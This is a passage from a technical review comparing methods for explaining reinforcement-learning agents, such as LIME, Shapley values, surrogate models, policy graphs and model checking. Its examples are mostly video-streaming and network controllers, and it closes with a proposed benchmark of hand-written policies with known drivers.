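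They averaged the absolute weights over 6,816 decisions, from a 48-chunk video streamed over 142 network recordings. Of the 25 inputs, the previous bitrate received 37.7% of the weight, the buffer 18.4% and the latest throughput 15.4%. No other input received more than 2.8%. To check this result, they replaced the low-weight inputs with their average values and ran the agent again. With only the top three inputs intact, video quality stayed very close to its level with all 25. Because this check intervenes on the inputs, it is evidence of which ones the agent uses.

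SIA's results partly agree with the LIME analysis. Jabbari and colleagues found that the last bitrate also had the highest Influence Score for most of a video, but the number of chunks remaining overtook it in the final fifth. The number of chunks remaining is not among the top seven inputs in the LIME analysis, so its average LIME weight was at most about 1.7%. Even if all of this weight fell in the last fifth of each video, it would average only 8.5% there.

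The disagreement could come from the agents rather than the methods, because Jabbari and colleagues adapted Pensieve and tracked the score on different recordings. Dethise and colleagues published their trained agent and data, so an engineer could settle the question by computing mutual information on the same 6,816 decisions. With 15 symbols per KPI and six bitrates, the mutual information expected by chance would be about 0.007 bits if successive decisions were independent.

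The two methods should still differ on the throughput history. LIME gave the latest reading 5.5 times the weight of the one before it. The gap in mutual information would probably be smaller, because a reading that the agent ignores still has mutual information with its actions if it is correlated with a reading the agent uses.

Jabbari and colleagues also compared the Influence Score with LIME and the Shapley-value method SHAP. All three gave similar distributions of scores for inputs with a single value, but this doesn't show that they agree, since two methods can give the same set of scores to different decisions. For inputs with a history or forecast, only the Influence Score had two peaks. The researchers attribute one to decisions driven by the current level and the other to decisions driven by the forecast trend. But the score's alignment weight could also create two peaks without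 any forecast. For example, a KPI with a constant divergence of 0.5 would score 0.5 when its most likely action matched the agent's and 0.07 when the two actions were far apart.

### Dividing credit for an action

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, divide the probability of an action among the features of the state. If some features are unknown, their method uses the average probability of the action over the situations that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent meets them. They prove that the Shapley value is the only division with four properties:

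- The credits add up to the difference between the action's probability with all features known and with none known.
- Features that always make the same difference get equal credit.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets none.
- For a policy that mixes two others, the credits mix in the same proportions.

In one example, a car turns right at a junction where a road sign gives a direction and a distance. One agent follows the direction and turns at random if it cannot see it. A second agent can work out the correct turn from either the direction or the distance. Both agents always turn right when they see the whole sign and would turn right half the time with no information, so the sign raises the probability of turning right by 0.5. The explanation credits this whole increase to the direction for the first agent, and splits it equally between direction and distance, 0.25 each, for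 the second. It therefore depends on how an agent would act with missing information, which cannot be learned from a log in which the sign is always complete.

These credits describe one state at a time, and averaging them does not give a global score. The earlier agent picks the lower of two bitrates 90% of the time when its buffer is low and 10% of the time when it is high. The buffer's credit for the lower bitrate is +0.4 when the buffer is low and −0.4 when it is high, so the average is zero, even though the buffer has 0.531 bits of mutual information with the action. The average is zero for every feature, because averaging over all situations turns each conditional probability back into the overall frequency of the action. An engineer can instead average the absolute credits or use SAGE, which divides a reduction in prediction error among the features.

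Beechey and colleagues also separate an agent's behaviour from its outcomes. In their example, a sign influences which way the agent turns but not how far it travels, because the left and right routes are equally long. Mutual information between a KPI and the action concerns only behaviour.

### Trees and rules that imitate the policy

A *surrogate* is a simpler model trained to copy the policy's choices. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) recorded 1,000 episodes from trained agents in each of three games and fitted decision trees, logistic regressions and linear regressions to the recorded choices. They used agents trained with several algorithms. In the maze game Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same reward as the agents trained with PPO and DQN. Linear regression did worst in most settings, partly because it predicts an action's index number and rounds it, as if action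 7 were between actions 6 and 8 in meaning.

Qian and colleagues' results on a lunar-landing game show why reward is a poor test of an explanation. The tree chose the same action as the DQN agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's reward. Logistic regression matched the agent in fewer states, 73%, yet earned 198.4% of its reward. A surrogate that earns twice as much as the agent must behave differently in important situations. They treat reward as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That order makes sense for choosing a replacement controller, but an explanation should be judged first by agreement.

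Agreement should also be compared with a baseline. If an agent takes one action 70% of the time, a surrogate that always predicts this action agrees with it 70% of the time. In two of the games, one of the agents always took the same action, so every surrogate copied it perfectly, although the mutual information between its states and actions would be zero.

METIS, an earlier tool for network controllers, also produces decision trees. Jabbari and colleagues report that its trees have 3,200 to 5,000 nodes and take about 30 minutes to retrain. If each split is binary, such a tree has roughly 1,600 to 2,500 leaves, each reached by its own list of conditions. An engineer can follow one decision through a tree of this size but can hardly read the whole policy from it.

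*Inductive logic programming* searches for a short set of if–then rules that reproduces recorded examples. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents in several simulations, including two robots that deliver requested shelves in a warehouse. Under one learned rule, a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north. Because such rules combine several conditions, they can describe an agent that acts when exactly one of two KPIs is favourable, a pattern that mutual information scores for individual KPIs miss.

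The warehouse rules were not very accurate. Their *activation rate*, the share of the agent's actions that the rules also produce in the same situation, rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. This measure ignores actions that the rules produce but the agent did not take, so rules that allowed every action in every situation would score 100%. An engineer should therefore also count how often the rules produce such actions.

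Veronese and colleagues then randomly changed the values of one feature at a time and recomputed the activation rate. The rate fell most when they changed what the robot was carrying or where the requested shelves were, and least when they changed the other robot's position. This resembles permutation importance, but they changed the rules' inputs, not the network's. Because the rules miss more than 70% of the agent's actions, the result is weak evidence about the agent. The rules for picking up a shelf were more reliable, and their activation rate stayed high in larger warehouses.

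### Sequences of actions

A *policy graph* has a node for each action and an arrow for each step from one action to the next, labelled with its frequency and average reward. In SIA's graph for the reactive streaming agent, the bitrate climbs from 750 to 1,850 and then 2,850 kbps, while the agent given forecasts makes larger jumps. A single score per KPI could not show this pattern.

When Dethise and colleagues held Pensieve's bandwidth constant at 1,200 kbps, which matches one of the available bitrates, the agent almost never chose that bitrate and alternated between others above and below it. Constant bandwidth has zero mutual information with the action, but a policy graph would show the alternation. This behavior had little effect on reward. The gap between the agent's average reward and the best possible if it could choose any bitrate stayed below 0.15 at every bandwidth tested, and was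 no larger near the bitrates it avoided.

The arrows in a policy graph do not show which KPI prompted a change. Each arrow also covers only one step, so an agent that always keeps a low bitrate for exactly three chunks has the same graph as one that has a one-in-three chance of leaving that bitrate after each chunk.

EXPLORA, another earlier network tool, builds graphs that combine states and actions. Jabbari and colleagues say it uses too much memory and can't handle new actions. They also report that SIA's action refiner raised one agent's reward by 25.7%, compared with 1.8% for EXPLORA, and another agent's by 12.0%, compared with 0.1% for METIS. These gains don't show which tool explains an agent more accurately.

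If a complete model of the environment exists, a *model checker* can compute the exact probability of a sequence. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) used a benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records, with 716 clinical states, 47 features and 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses. The trained policy had a survival probability of 87.51%, the highest that any policy can reach in this model. Model checking also showed that 21.6% of patients survived without ever receiving treatment, and that 54.1% received the maximum fluid dose without the drug at some point.

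Gross then shuffled the features. The fluid dose over the previous four hours was the most important in 93.4% of states, and disconnecting it from the network also lowered survival the most. Gross suggests that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, a possibility that the perfect survival score did not reveal. Such a policy could fail where past doses and conditions are related differently.

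The ranking does not show how far the previous dose was ahead of the next feature. The network was also trained on only 716 distinct states, so almost every shuffled input was new to it. Mutual information would have a different problem here, because a feature with a unique raw value in each state would identify the state and therefore the action. Such a feature would get the maximum score whether or not the policy used it. Dividing the features into bands would avoid this.

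### An agent designed to explain itself

The methods so far explain an existing agent. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, trained a new kind of policy network whose output has a readable form. The score of each action a is

f(a) = Σ θᵢ(a, x) xᵢ + b(a),

where x is the list of inputs, b(a) is a fixed preference for the action and a neural network calculates the weights θ. A penalty during training keeps these weights from changing sharply between similar situations. Each product θᵢxᵢ is the contribution of one input to the action's score.

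In the simulation, three phones each decided which of three base stations to connect to or disconnect from, based on 13 inputs. Over 15 test episodes, the self-explaining policy averaged a reward of 1.780, or 1.805 without the fixed preferences. An ordinary neural network averaged 1.803 and the best existing hand-written method 1.428. The standard deviation was at least 0.2 for each, so the self-explaining design did not clearly reduce the reward at this penalty setting, though stronger penalties did.

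Nowosadko and colleagues build a global explanation by comparing each input's contribution to the chosen action with its largest contribution to any other action. They group similar decisions before averaging, so that opposite contributions don't cancel out. Their scores correlated strongly with those from two standard methods, DeepLift and InputXGradient, but at best weakly with those from a third, GradientSHAP.

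The agreement with InputXGradient is partly by construction. That method multiplies each input by the rate at which the action's score changes with it. If the penalty keeps the weights nearly constant, this rate is approximately θᵢ, so the method calculates nearly the same product, θᵢxᵢ.

The explanation can also leave out an input that affects the weights. For example, if favourable KPIs are coded as 1 and unfavourable ones as −1, an agent that raises its bitrate when exactly one of two KPIs, x₁ and x₂, is favourable could score that action as −x₁x₂. The network could produce this score by giving x₁ a weight of −x₂ and x₂ a weight of zero. The explanation would then attribute the whole score to x₁, although both KPIs matter equally. The penalty discourages such weights but does not rule them out.

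### The speed claim

Jabbari and colleagues report that SIA takes 0.65 milliseconds to produce a local explanation of one decision, compared with 141 for SHAP and 159 for LIME, which makes SIA more than 200 times faster. SIA is faster because it looks up past counts, whereas SHAP and LIME run the network on many altered inputs. Those runs take longer, but they show how the network responds to changes in its input, which the counts do not.

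SIA's global explanation takes 0.61 milliseconds, but comparing this with 141 or 159 milliseconds would be misleading because those times are for single decisions. Summarising 1,000 decisions with SHAP would take about 141 seconds. For SIA, labelling the readings and updating the records takes 0.364 milliseconds per decision, or about 0.36 seconds for 1,000 decisions. Jabbari and colleagues do not specify whether the 0.61 milliseconds covers only the final calculation. If it does, SIA would be almost 400 times faster than SHAP overall.

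This speed advantage matters less for a global explanation, since nobody needs one between two decisions. Collecting the hours of video required for a reliable score takes far longer than either calculation. Speed matters more for local explanations of a live controller, although even 141 milliseconds would fit within the one-second control loop that Jabbari and colleagues target.

### A benchmark with known answers

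Jabbari and colleagues do not test their ranking on an agent whose actions have known causes. The two road-sign agents have known rules, but they illustrate Shapley values, not mutual information. Weak testing is common in this field. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies of explanations based on rules, logic and other symbols, and found inconsistent evaluation methods and few studies with human subjects. They recommend shared benchmarks.

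A suitable benchmark could run simple hand-written policies on real network recordings, which would preserve the natural links between KPIs. For example, suppose an agent picks the higher of two bitrates when bandwidth is High, unless its buffer is nearly empty. Bandwidth is High half the time, and the buffer is nearly empty in 10% of decisions, independently of bandwidth. The agent ignores throughput, which matches bandwidth 90% of the time. A method should then produce these results:

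| KPI | Used by the agent | Mutual information (bits) | Conditional on the other two KPIs (bits) | Actions changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | yes | 0.758 | 0.422 | 45% |
| Buffer | yes | 0.093 | 0.235 | 9% |
| Throughput | no | 0.424 | 0 | 0% |

Mutual information ranks throughput far above the buffer, even though the policy uses the buffer and not throughput. One simple way to score a method is to pair each used KPI with each unused one and count the share of pairs in which the used KPI scores higher. Mutual information gets one of the two pairs right, which is no better than guessing, while the conditional scores and shuffling get both right.

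However, throughput predicts this agent's actions better than the buffer does. The benchmark therefore needs separate answers for prediction, use by the policy, and effects in the real network. A method that claims to show what steers a policy should be judged by whether it finds the inputs the policy uses.

Other test policies could average recent readings, repeat the last bitrate, respond to a rare alarm, or act when exactly one of two KPIs is favourable. Hand-written rules are simpler than trained networks, so the benchmark should also include agents trained normally but with some inputs disconnected. The log would still record the disconnected KPIs, and any explanation in which the network uses them would be wrong. Forecasts would be especially useful to disconnect because they derive from past readings that the agent still receives.

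Each test should use many random seeds and logs of several lengths, from perhaps 300 to 100,000 decisions. The short logs would show how often an irrelevant KPI with 45 symbols outranks one with fewer symbols that does influence the agent's actions, and whether subtracting the mutual information expected by chance prevents this.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What it shows | Access needed | Main cost | Evidence of accuracy |
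|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information per KPI | Which KPIs predict the action | Log | Long log | No test against known drivers |
| LIME, averaged | Which inputs the action is sensitive to | Network and logged states | 159 ms per decision | Video quality held up with 3 of 25 inputs |
| Shapley values for behaviour | Each feature's share of an action's probability | Network and logged states | Subsets double with each feature | Proof from four properties |
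| Surrogate models | An approximate copy of the policy | Log | Fitting the model | 73–78% agreement for one lunar-landing agent |
| Learned rules | Conditions for each action | Log and hand-written features | Search for rules | Almost 30% of warehouse actions reproduced |
| Policy graph | Which actions follow which | Log | Counting transitions | Direct counts, with sampling error |
| Shuffling with model checking | Inputs used and probabilities of sequences | Network and model of the environment | Building all reachable states | Exact probabilities within the model |
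| Self-explaining network | Each input's contribution to an action's score | Control over training | Training a new agent | Mixed agreement with three other methods |
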